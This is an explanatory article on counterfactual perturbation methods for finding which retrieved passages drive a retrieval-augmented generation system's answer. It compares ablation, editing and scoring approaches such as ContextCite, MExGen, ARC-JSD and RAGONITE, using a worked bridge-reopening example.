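# Counterfactual Perturbation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation: Finding Which Sources Drive an Answer

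## The question the method answers

Counterfactual perturbation is a method for finding which texts in a language model's prompt produced its answer. An investigator removes or rewrites some of the texts, runs the model again and compares the new answer with the original. The method is usually applied to retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system fetches passages for a question and gives them to a language model, which writes the answer. Chat assistants that search the web before replying work this way, as do many tools that companies run over their own documents.

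The term "retrieval-augmented generation" comes from Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. Their system's retriever compared the question with 21 million 100-word chunks of Wikipedia and returned the few that matched best. A generator then wrote an answer from the question and those chunks. The paper called the Wikipedia index "non-parametric memory" and the generator's trained weights "parametric memory". People can read and replace the text in the index, but they can't read the weights that way.

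RAG designs have since multiplied. *Characterising and Analysing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Techniques* (Igbekele and Daramola, 2026) lists systems that edit a retrieved example, systems that generate first and retrieve afterwards, and "agentic" systems that route a question through several steps. Work on perturbation mostly assumes the basic design described in *Towards End-to-End Model-Agnostic Explanations for RAG Systems* (Sudhi, Bhat and colleagues, 2025), in which the question goes to the retriever, the retrieved documents and an instruction make up the prompt, and the generator turns the prompt into an answer.

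Suppose someone asks, "When does the Harrow Bridge reopen?" The retriever returns three passages. Passage A is a council notice that gives the date, 14 May. Passage B is a local news item that repeats it. Passage C is a history of the bridge that doesn't mention the closure. The system puts all three into a prompt with the question, and the model answers "14 May".

The *context* is all the retrieved text in the prompt. A *source* is any unit of the context that one can remove or alter. In this example a source is a passage, but it could also be a document, a sentence or a group of passages.

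Which source produced the answer? The council notice and the news item both give the date. Most readers would pick the notice because it is official, but the model may have relied on the notice, the news item, both, or conceivably neither, and the answer would still read "14 May".

The original RAG design offered a partial answer. Its generator processed each retrieved document separately and the system combined the results, so Lewis and colleagues could compute how much each document influenced each word. When the system wrote a quiz clue about Hemingway, a document that mentioned *The Sun Also Rises* had the most weight at the word "Sun", and a different document had the most weight at "A Farewell to Arms". A system that puts all the documents into a single prompt doesn't produce these weights.

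### Supporting an answer and causing it

Many systems offer citations instead, but a citation may not show where a statement came from. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) explain why in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. Suppose a model answers that the capital of Germany is Berlin and cites a document that says so. The citation is correct, but the model may have learned the answer in training and picked out the document afterwards because it agreed. They call this post-rationalisation. The printed answer and citation would be the same if the model had taken the answer from the document.

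Wallat and colleagues also tried to observe this directly. They took short statements that Command R+, a model trained for RAG, had already made and cited, appended only the text of those statements to other documents, and ran the model again. When the statement reappeared, the model cited the altered document 12% of the time if that document was random, and 57% of the time if it was one the model had rated relevant but never cited. They conclude that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness, which seems to me a stronger claim than the test supports.

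The result shows that matching words can be enough for a document to be cited. It doesn't measure how often ordinary citations are wrong, because relevant documents don't usually contain planted phrases.

A passage can also shape the answer without being cited. In *ProvenAI*, Faizan and Alharthi (2026) describe a question about whether two film directors shared a nationality. Their system retrieved ten passages, and its citations passed an audit against the benchmark's list of supporting documents. But when they removed passages one at a time, removing one of the cited passages had only a weak effect, while removing any of seven uncited ones shifted the output. The count of seven calls for some caution because their measure registers changes in wording as well as substance, and they set the cut-off for "influential" so that about half the passages normally clear it.

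The standard automatic check doesn't show which sources drove an answer either. It uses a second model to judge whether a passage supports a claim. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, found that its verdicts were no better than chance at predicting whether a claim came from the passages or from the answering model's training. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, likewise argue that an answer's agreement with the context is no evidence that the context governed the answer.

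Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) distinguished two relations between sources and answers in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, and the field now uses their terms. *Corroborative attribution* identifies the sources that support an answer, whether or not the model used them. *Contributive attribution* identifies the sources that caused the model to give it. A corroborative attribution would still hold if another model had written the same answer, because the same documents would support it, but a contributive attribution holds only for the model that wrote the answer.

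The difference between supporting an answer and causing it is clearest when a model misreads a source, a case that Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) use to motivate *CONTEXTCITE*. Suppose the council notice in the bridge example instead read "closed on 14 March, reopens on 14 May", and the model answered "14 March". No passage supports that answer, so a search for corroboration would find nothing. But the notice still caused the answer, because without it the model would have had no reason to produce that date. Someone trying to correct the error needs to look at that line of the notice.

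In this work, saying that a source caused an answer means only that the answer, or its probability, would have been different without the source. Worledge and colleagues first framed the idea for training data, comparing the model with one that never trained on the document in question. Testing this directly requires retraining the model. In an appendix, they apply the same idea to sources in the prompt and ask what the model would have written without the source, which requires only running the model again.

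### The recipe and its notation

The investigator runs the system as usual and keeps the answer, then changes the context, for example by deleting passage A or replacing its date with another. The investigator then runs the same model on the altered prompt, with the same question and instruction, compares the new answer with the original, and attributes any difference to the change.

Sudhi and colleagues describe nearly the same sequence but count splitting the prompt into parts as a separate step. They also apply it to the retriever, deleting words from a document to see how this weakens its match with the question. The procedure doesn't require access to the model's inner workings, so Zhou, Mulhem and Schwab, in *Explicabilité par Perturbations pour les Systèmes RAG*, class it among "post-hoc" explanations, which treat the system as a black box.

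An *ablation* is a version of the context with one or more sources removed. The *counterfactual answer* is the answer the model gives when the context is changed by removal or rewriting. One can also compare contexts without generating new text, by measuring the probability the model assigns to the original answer under the altered context.

That probability needs some notation, which follows Cohen-Wang and colleagues. Call the question Q, the context C and the original answer R. The context consists of d sources, s1 to sd. A vector v of d zeros and ones records which of them stay in, with 1 for a source that remains and 0 for one that goes. Write C(v) for the context that results. Then

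f(v) = P(R | C(v), Q)

is the probability that the model assigns to the original answer under that ablation. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, so f(v) is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, each given the tokens before it. When v is all ones, f(v) is the probability of the answer with the full context. When v is all zeros, the model has only the question.

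A high value of f does not show that the answer is true, because f is computed for whatever answer the model gave. In the misreading case, that answer is "14 March". Cohen-Wang and colleagues also apply f to a single sentence or phrase of the answer, using the probability of those words given everything the model had written before them.

In the original bridge example d is 3, and v lists A, B and C in that order. The invented probabilities of "14 May" are these:

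| Passages with the date that remain | v with C kept | v with C removed | f(v) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 0) | 0.90 |
| A only | (1, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 0) | 0.88 |
| B only | (0, 1, 1) | (0, 1, 0) | 0.86 |
| Neither | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | 0.10 |

Passage C makes no difference in any row. Passages A and B matter, since the probability falls sharply when both are removed. Removing only one barely changes it because the other repeats the date, which makes it hard to divide the credit between them. The 0.10 in the last row could come from a guess or from something the model learned in training.

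In practice, an investigator seldom has results for every possible ablation. The number of ablations grows from eight with three sources to more than a million with twenty, and each requires a run of the model. ContextCite, the method of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, estimates its scores from a small sample of ablations.

### Origins in earlier work on explanation

Researchers were removing parts of inputs to explain models well before RAG existed. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, erased single words from film reviews and measured the change in the log-likelihood (the logarithm of the probability) of the correct sentiment label. Some words had negative importance, meaning the classifier did better without them. One was "revelatory", which praised a performance in a review that called the film flat. Li and colleagues also trained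 a program to find the smallest set of words whose removal would flip a decision.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, an earlier method that also uses a vector of zeros and ones to record which parts of an input are present. LIME samples many partial versions of the input and fits a simple linear model to the resulting outputs. In one test, a classifier distinguished newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy, but LIME traced a prediction to words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either topic. A person looking for plausible evidence in the post would probably not have picked those words.

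Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that LIME and five other methods share the form of a base value plus a contribution from each part that is present. They proved that only one rule for setting the contributions meets three conditions they considered desirable. That rule is the Shapley value, which comes from game theory, where it is used to divide a joint payoff among players. They called their own method SHAP.

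In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) give the broadest account of this family, fitting 26 methods into a single framework. They argue that each method is defined by three choices: how to remove part of the input, which model behaviour to watch, and how to summarise each part's influence. They trace the underlying logic to John Stuart Mill's method of difference. If two cases differ in only one circumstance, and the effect appears in only one of them, that circumstance is the cause or an indispensable part of the cause.

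The first of these choices seems easier with retrieved text than it was with earlier models. Most of those models could not accept an input with a gap in it, as Lundberg and Lee note, so investigators had to fill the gap with an average or a neutral value. A language model can accept a prompt with a passage deleted. The output is harder to handle, because a classifier returns a label, while a language model returns prose, which can change its wording and keep its meaning. The bridge table avoids that difficulty by holding the answer fixed and recording its probability. It leaves open the last of Covert and colleagues' choices, which is how to turn eight probabilities into one number each for A, B and C.

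## Altering the context: what is changed and what else changes with it

To find out what the council notice contributed, an investigator has to decide how much of the context to alter and how. Deleting the whole notice shows whether the answer depended on it, but not which line mattered. Deleting only "14 May" tests that line, but leaves the incomplete sentence "The bridge reopens on", which would not appear in a real notice.

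### Choosing the unit

Documents and passages are the obvious units in a RAG system, because the retriever returns them, citations point to them and an administrator can delete them from the index. A prompt holds few of them, so testing each one takes few runs. But a long passage may contain only one sentence that matters, and a single score covers the whole passage. Testing individual sentences is more precise, and the remaining text usually still reads normally when one is removed. Testing individual words is more precise still, but it takes many more runs and leaves many sentences broken.

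*RAG-Ex* (Sudhi, Bhat and colleagues, 2024), an early perturbation tool for RAG, alters one unit at a time and scores it by how much the answer changes. Its code lets the user choose words or sentences as units and offers six alterations. For a sentence, these are leaving it out, inserting random words in and around it, replacing its named entities with random words, reordering it, swapping some of its words for synonyms, and swapping some for antonyms.

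The simplest alteration, leaving out one token at a time, was the most accurate way to find the critical tokens, according to the survey *Towards Trustworthy Retrieval Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (2025). In their 2025 follow-up, Sudhi and colleagues also found that leaving units out was the most intuitive option, and they used sentences as the units for explaining answers.

The main test compared the tool's choices with the parts of the prompt that users had marked as significant. The F1 score, which combines the share of the tool's choices that users had marked with the share of users' marks that the tool found, was 76.9%. But users can only mark what they think should matter, so a tool would lose points for correctly finding that a model relied on an odd word nobody would think to mark.

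Removing a small unit also often has little effect on the output. In *KGRAG-Ex*, Balanos, Chasanis and colleagues (2025) ran RAG-Ex with windows of different sizes and saw this when they removed one or two tokens. Removing whole chunks or paragraphs sometimes had inconsistent effects, and they settled on five tokens. A language model can often predict a missing word from the rest of the sentence, so a low score for a single word is weak evidence that the model did not use it.

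In *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025) present MExGen, a method that splits the context into paragraphs, sentences, phrases and words. It scores the large units first, breaks up only those with the highest scores, and then scores the pieces. The resulting explanation gives scores for individual words in a few important sentences and for whole sentences elsewhere. For a context of ten sentences with twenty words each, dropping each sentence in turn and then each word of the highest-scoring sentence takes 30 runs, compared with 200 for dropping every word in turn.

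MExGen decides what to break up by rescaling the scores so that the lowest becomes −1 and the highest becomes 1. If ξ_s is the score of unit s, the rescaled score is

ψ_s = 2(ξ_s − min ξ) / (max ξ − min ξ) − 1.

MExGen breaks up a unit if its ψ_s reaches a chosen threshold and is among the k highest. In the bridge example, suppose each passage's score is the fall in f when that passage alone is missing. The scores are 0.04 for A, 0.02 for B and 0 for C, which give ψ_s values of 1, 0 and −1. With a threshold of 0.5, MExGen would break up only A, although B contains the same date. Unless all the scores are equal, some unit gets a 1, so the method examines the words of a passage even when removing any single passage makes little difference to f.

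Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested MExGen by removing the units it ranked highest, up to a fifth of the text, and measuring how much the output changed. On questions about short Wikipedia paragraphs, with Llama-3-8B, MExGen scored between 54.9 and 57.0, depending on the scoring algorithm. PartitionSHAP, an existing tool that works on spans of tokens, scored 38.5. MExGen did better on seven of the eight model-dataset pairs.

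The 54.9 came from dropping one unit at a time, so much of the advantage may come from the choice of units, although PartitionSHAP also removes larger parts of the text at once. The units mattered less to readers: in a study with 88 machine-learning practitioners, 56.2% preferred mixed units to whole sentences, a margin small enough to be due to chance.

### Perturbing a knowledge graph

Some RAG systems retrieve from a knowledge graph, in which nodes stand for entities and edges for the relations between them. A graph of the bridge story might have a node for the Harrow Bridge and a node for 14 May, connected by an edge labelled "reopens on". Removing the edge deletes that one fact without leaving a partial sentence, whereas removing the bridge's node deletes every fact about the bridge.

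KGRAG-Ex perturbs the shortest path it finds in the graph for the user's question by removing nodes, edges or whole triplets (two nodes and the relation between them). On one set of exam questions, this took an average of 20 model calls per explanation, compared with 65 for RAG-Ex.

*XGRAG* (Li, Bladinieres and colleagues, 2026) first merges retrieved nodes that name the same thing, such as "Gold Watch", "Watch" and "The Watch", because deleting only one of them would leave the same information in the others. The system answers the question from the merged graph, then answers it again after each change to the graph. A change removes a node with all its edges, removes a single edge, or replaces an entity's name with a synonym. A component's score is the dissimilarity between the original and new answers, divided by the largest such value for that question.

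Across three question-answering datasets, XGRAG had an F1 of 0.62 when removing nodes, while RAG-Ex had 0.54 when removing words. The XGRAG paper describes its method as better on every measure at both levels of detail, but in its own results, precision among the top-ranked tenth of units was lower for XGRAG removing edges (0.22) than for RAG-Ex removing sentences (0.35).

The ground-truth labels are a bigger problem. Li and colleagues labeled a node or edge as important if its text resembled the model's answer. This measures whether the text corroborates the answer, so a high F1 doesn't show that the method found the components that caused the answer.

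The merging step seems to matter. When Li and colleagues left it out on "Goldilocks and the Three Bears", the only story where they tested this, F1 fell from 0.71 to 0.41. On the same story, removing edges gave an F1 of 0.32 and injecting synonyms gave 0.23. Li and colleagues say that removing a node produces the strongest signal because it deletes the most information.

### Five operations

Once the unit is chosen, there are at least five ways to perturb it. The table shows each one applied to passage A, the council notice.

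| Operation | What happens to the notice | What the investigator can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | It disappears from the prompt | Whether the model still reaches the answer from what remains |
| Placeholder | "[text removed]" stands in its place | The same, with the other passages still in their slots |
| Replacement | A notice about parking permits takes its place | The same, with the length roughly unchanged too |
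| Editing a fact | "14 May" becomes "21 May" | Whether the answer follows the date in this passage |
| Duplication | It appears twice | Whether repetition gives it more weight |

Editing can give the most specific evidence, whereas deletion can only show that an answer went away. If the date in one line is changed to "21 May" and the model then answers "21 May", it almost certainly took the date from that line, because that date appears nowhere else.

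In *Why So Gullible?*, Hong, Kim and colleagues (2023) made such edits automatically by replacing the correct answer with a random entity of the same type, for example replacing Michael Jordan with Kobe Bryant. GPT-3.5 answered 53.2% of test questions correctly with unedited documents, 36.8% with no documents, and 24.2% when 35% of the documents contained a swap. GPT-3.5 is an old model, and newer ones may resist better. Hong and colleagues also warn that swapped text can be unrealistic, and had GPT-4 write more convincing false documents.

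An edit also introduces a contradiction into the prompt. The notice now gives 21 May, but the news item still gives 14 May. If the model keeps answering "14 May", it may not have used the notice at all, or it may have used both sources and given more weight to the news item.

Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, shows how strong this kind of conflict can be. Liu hid a four-digit code in a long text and measured how far the log-probability of the correct code fell. The fall was 9 to 110 times as large when at least one other statement in the context gave a different code for the same item. Editing every copy of the date would remove the conflict, but it would no longer test the notice alone.

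In *CUE-R*, Jain and Vedam (2026) compared removing, replacing and duplicating a retrieved passage. For each question, they retrieved five passages and chose one as the target, preferably one that the model reported using and that the benchmark listed as support. They then altered the target and ran the model again. Questions in both benchmarks, HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA, need facts from more than one article. The table gives the share of correct answers, based on 200 questions in the first row and 100 in each of the others.

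| Benchmark and model | Original | Removed | Replaced | Duplicated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen-3 8B | 0.585 | 0.285 | 0.270 | 0.585 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA, Qwen-3 8B | 0.540 | 0.390 | 0.370 | 0.510 |
| HotpotQA, GPT-5.2 | 0.690 | 0.480 | 0.490 | 0.670 |

Removing the target and replacing it harmed the answers almost equally. In one HotpotQA question about a county's population, removing the article on that county changed the answer from "9,984" to "Unknown". In a separate run on about 99 questions, correctness was 0.354 whether the replacement passage was random, similar to the question or similar to the target. The targets were chosen because they looked important, so these figures don't show what removing a typical passage would do.

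Duplicating a passage left most answers unchanged, but for one question it lowered the model's stated confidence in a correct answer from 0.9 to 0.5. Jain and Vedam capture changes like this with a "trace divergence" score. Half of the score depends on which passages the model lists as used. On HotpotQA with Qwen, it averaged 0.074 for duplication and 0.632 for removal.

Part of the removal score comes from how it is measured. If the model listed the target as used in the original run, it can't list the target after removal, so the score rises even when the answer stays the same. Duplication doesn't have this problem, so its small score is more informative.

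### Side effects of an alteration

Altering one passage changes the length of the prompt, the mix of text in it and how the model allocates attention, all at once. Jain and Vedam therefore call their results "interventional sensitivity" rather than causal contribution in the strongest sense.

Length is the easiest of these to study separately. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, inserted irrelevant text between the material needed for a problem and the question about it. With the problems stretched to 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B could still reproduce 970 of 1,000 word for word, but its accuracy on the problems fell by 24.2%. Accuracy also fell when the filler was only whitespace, and when the researchers blocked the model from attending to the filler.

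Liu disputes the explanation. In the hidden-code task, a small Qwen model was still 96% to 99% accurate with 32,000 tokens of visible, neutral filler. When Liu hid the same filler from the model's attention and kept the original position numbers, accuracy dropped to between 48% and 54%. Liu attributes the drop to long gaps in the position numbers, which never occur in the model's training. Whitespace was harmful in another way. On exam questions padded to 4,096 tokens, the same model scored 57.5% with neutral text and 36.0% with whitespace.

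Deleting one passage usually shortens a prompt by a few hundred tokens, a much smaller change than in these experiments. *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026) tested changes closer to that size, padding each item in a batch from about 136 tokens to 326, and found no substantial effect on performance. If length does matter, deleting a passage should help the model slightly, which would lead the investigator to underrate useful passages and give useless ones negative scores.

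The CUE-R results also make it unlikely that a shorter prompt explains most of the average drop. Replacing passages did about as much harm as removing them, even though replacement keeps the number of passages the same and the length roughly the same. A shorter prompt could still matter for a particular question.

Position is harder to hold fixed. Deleting the council notice moves the news item to the front, where the model may use it more. Du and colleagues put their key material at the start of the prompt because earlier research had found it the easiest place to retrieve from. In CUE-R, a duplicate at the front produced a trace divergence of 0.086, compared with 0.045 for one at the end. RAGE, a tool by Rorseth and colleagues, perturbs the order of sources directly. If the passages are numbered, deleting one also means either renumbering the rest or leaving a gap.

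A deletion can also break a reference. Suppose the notice reads, "The Harrow Bridge is closed for repairs. It reopens on 14 May." If the investigator deletes the first sentence, it is no longer clear what "it" refers to, and the model may decline to answer. The first sentence then gets a high score although it contains no date. The score correctly reflects that the answer depended on that sentence to identify "it", but a reader may wrongly take it to mean that the sentence supplied the date.

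### Irrelevant text can change the answer

Replacement avoids some of these problems by keeping the slot full, but the text that fills it has effects of its own. Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, put short statements in front of the prompt "The capital of Germany is" and measured the change in the logit of "Berlin". (A logit is the raw score that a model gives a token before turning scores into probabilities.)

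| Kind of statement added | Change in the logit of "Berlin" |
|---|---|
| States the answer | +4.8 |
| Names the capital of France | +1.8 |
| The single word "Calculator" | −0.2 |
| Short remark about computers | −1.1 |
| Longer remark about computers | −2.3 |
| Gives Munich as the capital | −2.6 |

In this example, a sentence about computers did nearly as much harm as a false answer. Kukreja and colleagues also found that irrelevant text hurt performance on larger sets of facts and on four other tasks. They traced part of the effect to about ten attention heads in each model, the components that move information between positions in the text. Blocking those heads from attending to the context recovered an average of 57% of the lost accuracy across the four tasks.

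This seems to conflict with Liu's finding that neutral filler is harmless, but Liu's model had to copy a code stated in the prompt, whereas "Berlin" has to come from the model's training. Filler may do more harm when the prompt doesn't contain the answer. That can't be the full explanation, because the four tasks included questions with supporting passages in the prompt. Whatever the explanation, an investigator who swaps the council notice for one about parking permits can't assume that the new text is neutral.

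### The objection from unfamiliar inputs

Before RAG was common, researchers studying model explanations raised the more general concern that removing part of an input may make it unlike anything the model saw in training. If the output then changes, the cause could be either the missing information or the unfamiliar input.

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019) made this argument about images with pixels removed. They retrained the model on the altered images before measuring the loss. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) extended the argument to text in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They argued that explanations based on unfamiliar inputs partly reflect accidents such as the model's random starting weights, and proposed including altered inputs in training.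 Both remedies require training the model, so someone who can only send prompts to a finished model can't use them.

How much the objection matters depends on the unit. RAG prompts vary in the number and relevance of their passages, so removing one of three passages still leaves an ordinary prompt. This is a good reason to prefer passages, or at least whole sentences. The objection is much stronger against deleting words, and against hiding text from the model's attention while keeping its position numbers, which is the alteration that caused the damage in Liu's experiment.

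Staying close to the original prompt may also help. MExGen's version of LIME alters only a few units at a time, while standard LIME often removes many. Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared the two on news summaries, using the same units and number of runs, and their version was clearly better at finding the parts that mattered. However, the test removed at most about a fifth of the text, which suits a method that makes only small changes.

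A more direct remedy for broken references is to make each unit self-contained before altering anything. A person or a program could change "It reopens on 14 May" to "The Harrow Bridge reopens on 14 May". The investigator then has to run the model on the rewritten context and check that it gives the same answer as it did with the original. Even if it does, the resulting scores strictly describe the rewritten prompt rather than the original.

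Placeholders keep the other passages in their original positions, but they can affect the output themselves. *Masks Can Be Distracting* (2025) tested extra mask tokens in LLaDA, a diffusion language model, which generates text by filling in masked positions rather than writing from left to right. The extra masks lowered performance by up to 27 percentage points, while extra dots lowered it by at most 10. Masks have a special role in diffusion models, so the size of the effect may not carry over to ordinary language models. More elaborate fillers don't clearly help. When Monteiro Paes and colleagues used a second model to fill the gaps left by missing words, they saw no measurable gain over leaving the gaps empty.

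### Matched control removals

An investigator can also measure the side effects and subtract them. The simplest way is to remove an irrelevant passage of the same length and see what happens. If removing the notice lowers the probability of "14 May" by 0.04, and removing an equally long irrelevant passage lowers it by 0.03, only 0.01 is left to credit to the notice. The full prompt drops out of this calculation, leaving

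effect of A = f(control removed) − f(A removed).

In the bridge table, with passage C as the control, this is 0.90 − 0.86 = 0.04. Removing C had no side effect there, so the correction does not change the result.

C is a poor control in other respects. It comes last in the prompt, so removing it moves no other passage, while removing A moves two. It is also about the bridge, so it might help the model in a way that isn't obvious from reading it. A better design would add an unrelated passage of the same length next to the notice, confirm that the model still answers "14 May", and then compare removing that passage with removing the notice. Both removals would shorten the prompt equally and shift the later passages by the same amount.

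Liu recommends a similar check for claims about length, with visible neutral text in the same positions. Kukreja and colleagues found that even short irrelevant statements differ in their effects, so repeating the comparison with several unrelated passages would be safer than relying on one. If the estimates for the notice range from 0.01 to 0.06 depending on the filler, a difference of 0.02 between the notice and the news item is too small to rank them.

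## Measuring how much the answer changed

The figures in the bridge table are probabilities, but many commercial services return only the text of an answer. Without probabilities, an investigator has to generate a new answer from each altered context and measure how much it differs from the original.

### Scoring the original answer

Investigators usually obtain the probability of the original answer under an altered context by *teacher forcing*. *Source Attribution in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Nematov, Kalai and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to retrieved documents. The investigator gives the model the altered prompt, then the original answer one token at a time. Before adding each token, the investigator records the probability the model assigns to it. The investigator adds the token even if the model gives a different token a higher probability.

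If the answer R consists of the tokens r1 to rT, its log-probability under the altered context C(v) is the sum

log P(R | C(v), Q) = Σ_t log P(r_t | r_1, …, r_{t−1}, C(v), Q).

Suppose "14 May" is two tokens. The table gives invented probabilities and their natural logarithms, first with the full context and then without the two passages that contain the date.

| Token | Full context | Log | Without A and B | Log |
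|---|---|---|---|---|
| "14" | 0.92 | −0.08 | 0.125 | −2.08 |
| "May" | 0.98 | −0.02 | 0.80 | −0.22 |
| Whole answer | 0.90 | −0.10 | 0.10 | −2.30 |

The log-probability falls by 2.20, making the answer nine times less probable. Nearly all of the fall comes from "14", since a model that has to guess a date may still assign "May" a high probability after "14".

Teacher forcing takes one run per alteration and generates no new text, so luck in sampling doesn't affect the comparison. It does require open weights, or a service that reports probabilities for text the user supplies. The logarithm also treats equal ratios alike. A fall from 0.90 to 0.45 and a fall from 0.010 to 0.005 both count as 0.69, although a user would notice only the first. (ContextCite uses a related scale, the logit, when it fits its scores.)

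The main weakness of this score is that it depends on the answer's exact wording. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, give the example of "Targeted radiation therapy is suggested" and "We suggest targeted radiation therapy". A model may assign these sentences very different probabilities, although they give the same advice. In the bridge case, the model might copy "reopens" from the council notice. Without the notice, it might generate "will open again on 14 May" instead, and the original sentence would become less probable even though the date hadn't changed. Scoring only the tokens of the date reduces this problem.

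### Comparing newly generated answers

The alternative is to let the model write a new answer and compare it with the original. Exact match is the simplest comparison, and it works for short answers in a fixed format. For other answers, it is too strict, because it would count "May 14" as a change from "14 May".

Embedding similarity is less strict. An embedding model turns each answer into a vector, a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and the investigator computes the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. A cosine of 1 means that they point the same way. Two sentences that differ only in a date share their topic and nearly all their words. "The bridge reopens on 21 May" may therefore score close to 1 against the original, even though the change of date matters most to someone planning a journey.

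Rescaling the similarity can also make a small change look large. XGRAG, the knowledge-graph method of Li and colleagues, divides every change by the largest one for that question. Its top component therefore always scores 1, even if the raw change is 0.02 and could be a difference in phrasing.

A judging model is a second language model that compares the two answers. It can be instructed to ignore wording and treat a different date as a different answer. Each comparison requires another model call, and the judging model can make mistakes.

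An investigator who has edited a fact can often measure the change without a judge. In *When Failures Propagate*, Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026) plant a false value in retrieved text and search the answer for it. They call the result "resisted" if the answer is still correct, "absorbed" if it contains the false value, and "derailed" if it is wrong in some other way. If the notice is edited to give 21 May, the answer "21 May" is absorbed and "late June" is derailed.

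| Measure | What it requires | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the original answer | Token probabilities for supplied text | A paraphrase counts as a change |
| Exact match | Generated text | A different format counts as a change |
| Embedding similarity | Generated text and an embedding model | A changed date leaves the score high |
| Judging model | Generated text and a second language model | The judge misreads an answer or applies the wrong standard |

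### ARC-JSD: comparing whole distributions

At each step, a model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, but the log-probability of the original answer uses only the probability of the token that appears in that answer. ARC-JSD, which Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) present in *Attributing Response to Context*, uses the whole distribution. It removes one sentence from the context, teacher-forces the original answer, and compares the next-token distribution at each position with the one under the full context.

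The comparison uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence. For two distributions P and P′, with M as their average,

JSD(P, P′) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(P′ ‖ M), where KL(P ‖ M) = Σ_x P(x) log₂(P(x) / M(x)).

The divergence is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 bit if no token is possible under both. If removing a sentence lowers a token's probability from 0.9 to 0.1, and one other token has all the remaining probability in both cases, the divergence is 0.53 bits. If the probability falls only from 0.90 to 0.86, the divergence is about 0.003 bits. The sentence's score is the sum of the divergences at every position of the answer.

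The values for single tokens can show which part of the answer a source affected. In the answer "A mosquito has two wings", "two" contributed the most to the divergence when the method removed the sentence that mentions a pair of wings. But a divergence is never negative, so it can't distinguish a sentence that supported the answer from one that contradicted it. If a fourth passage wrongly gave 21 May, removing it would make "14 May" more probable, yet the passage would still get a positive score. The change in the answer's log-probability would show the direction of the effect.

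Li, Chen and colleagues tested ARC-JSD on three question-answering benchmarks with four models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. They counted a result as correct if the benchmark labeled the top-ranked sentence as support. On average, ARC-JSD's accuracy was about 10.7% higher than that of the other methods, including ContextCite. These labels are corroborative, so the test shows only that the method is good at finding supporting sentences.

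The method takes one run per sentence, plus one for the full context. It averages about 95 runs on MuSiQue, the benchmark with the longest contexts, compared with 32 or 256 for the two versions of ContextCite in the test. Li, Chen and colleagues report speed-ups of up to three times. The 32-run version of ContextCite needs fewer runs on contexts of this length, but it was less accurate.

They also suggest that if every sentence scores below 0.02 bits, the system should report that it used no retrieved evidence. That would be a mistake in the bridge example. If "14 May" is treated as a single token, removing the notice gives about 0.003 bits, removing the news item gives less, and removing the history gives 0. All three scores are below the threshold, but the answer depends on having at least one of the two passages with the date.

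The published examples make the threshold harder to interpret because their scores must be on some other scale. A token can add at most 1 bit to the score, but the top sentence for the four-word answer "Amos and Wilfrid Ayre" has a score of 41.86.

### RAGONITE: comparing regenerated answers

RAGONITE answers questions over a company's internal wiki. Saha Roy, Foltyn and colleagues (2025), in *Evidence Contextualization and Counterfactual Attribution for Conversational QA over Heterogeneous Data*, designed its attribution step to work with closed models, so it compares only generated text. The procedure is as follows:

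1. Group passages with similar content, so that a near-copy can't make up for a removed passage.
2. Remove one group from the context.
3. Generate a new answer m times from the passages that remain.
4. Compute the cosine similarity between the original answer and each new one, placing the question in front of both.
5. Average the m similarities and subtract the average from one. This gives the group's raw contribution, c.
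6. Repeat for every group, then convert the contributions into shares that add up to 100%.

The last step uses a softmax, in which group i receives the share

exp(c_i / t) / Σ_k exp(c_k / t).

The temperature t controls how concentrated the shares are in the top group. In the bridge example, the notice and the news item form one group and the history forms another. Suppose m is 3. Without the notice and the news item, the new answers have similarities of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.65 to the original. The average is 0.60, so c is 0.40. Without the history, the similarities are 0.91, 0.93 and 0.95. The average is 0.93, so c is 0.07.

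With a temperature of t = 1, the shares are 58% and 42%. With t = 0.05, the value Saha Roy and colleagues chose, they are 99.9% and 0.1%. The answers are the same, so the percentages don't measure how much of the answer came from each group. Saha Roy and colleagues lowered the temperature because the shares otherwise came out nearly equal, for instance 20% for the top group and about 16% for each of five others. In one of their screenshots, the top group has 67.32% and the next has 15.13%. If the system used t = 0.05 there, the gap in average similarity was only about 0.07.

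The shares of credit add up to 100% even when nothing in the context affected the answer. If every removal left the answer identical, each group would get an equal share.

To evaluate the method, Saha Roy and colleagues wrote ConfQuestions, a benchmark of 300 questions, each in English and German, about 215 wiki pages. They compared RAGONITE with a "naive" baseline that gives the most credit to the passage most similar to the answer. They counted an attribution as correct if the top passage came from the page that contains the right answer. They left out questions for which the retriever had missed that page, leaving 364 of the 600 versions.

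| Questions (number) | Naive | Removal, no grouping | Removal with grouping |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (364) | 0.772 | 0.791 | 0.799 |
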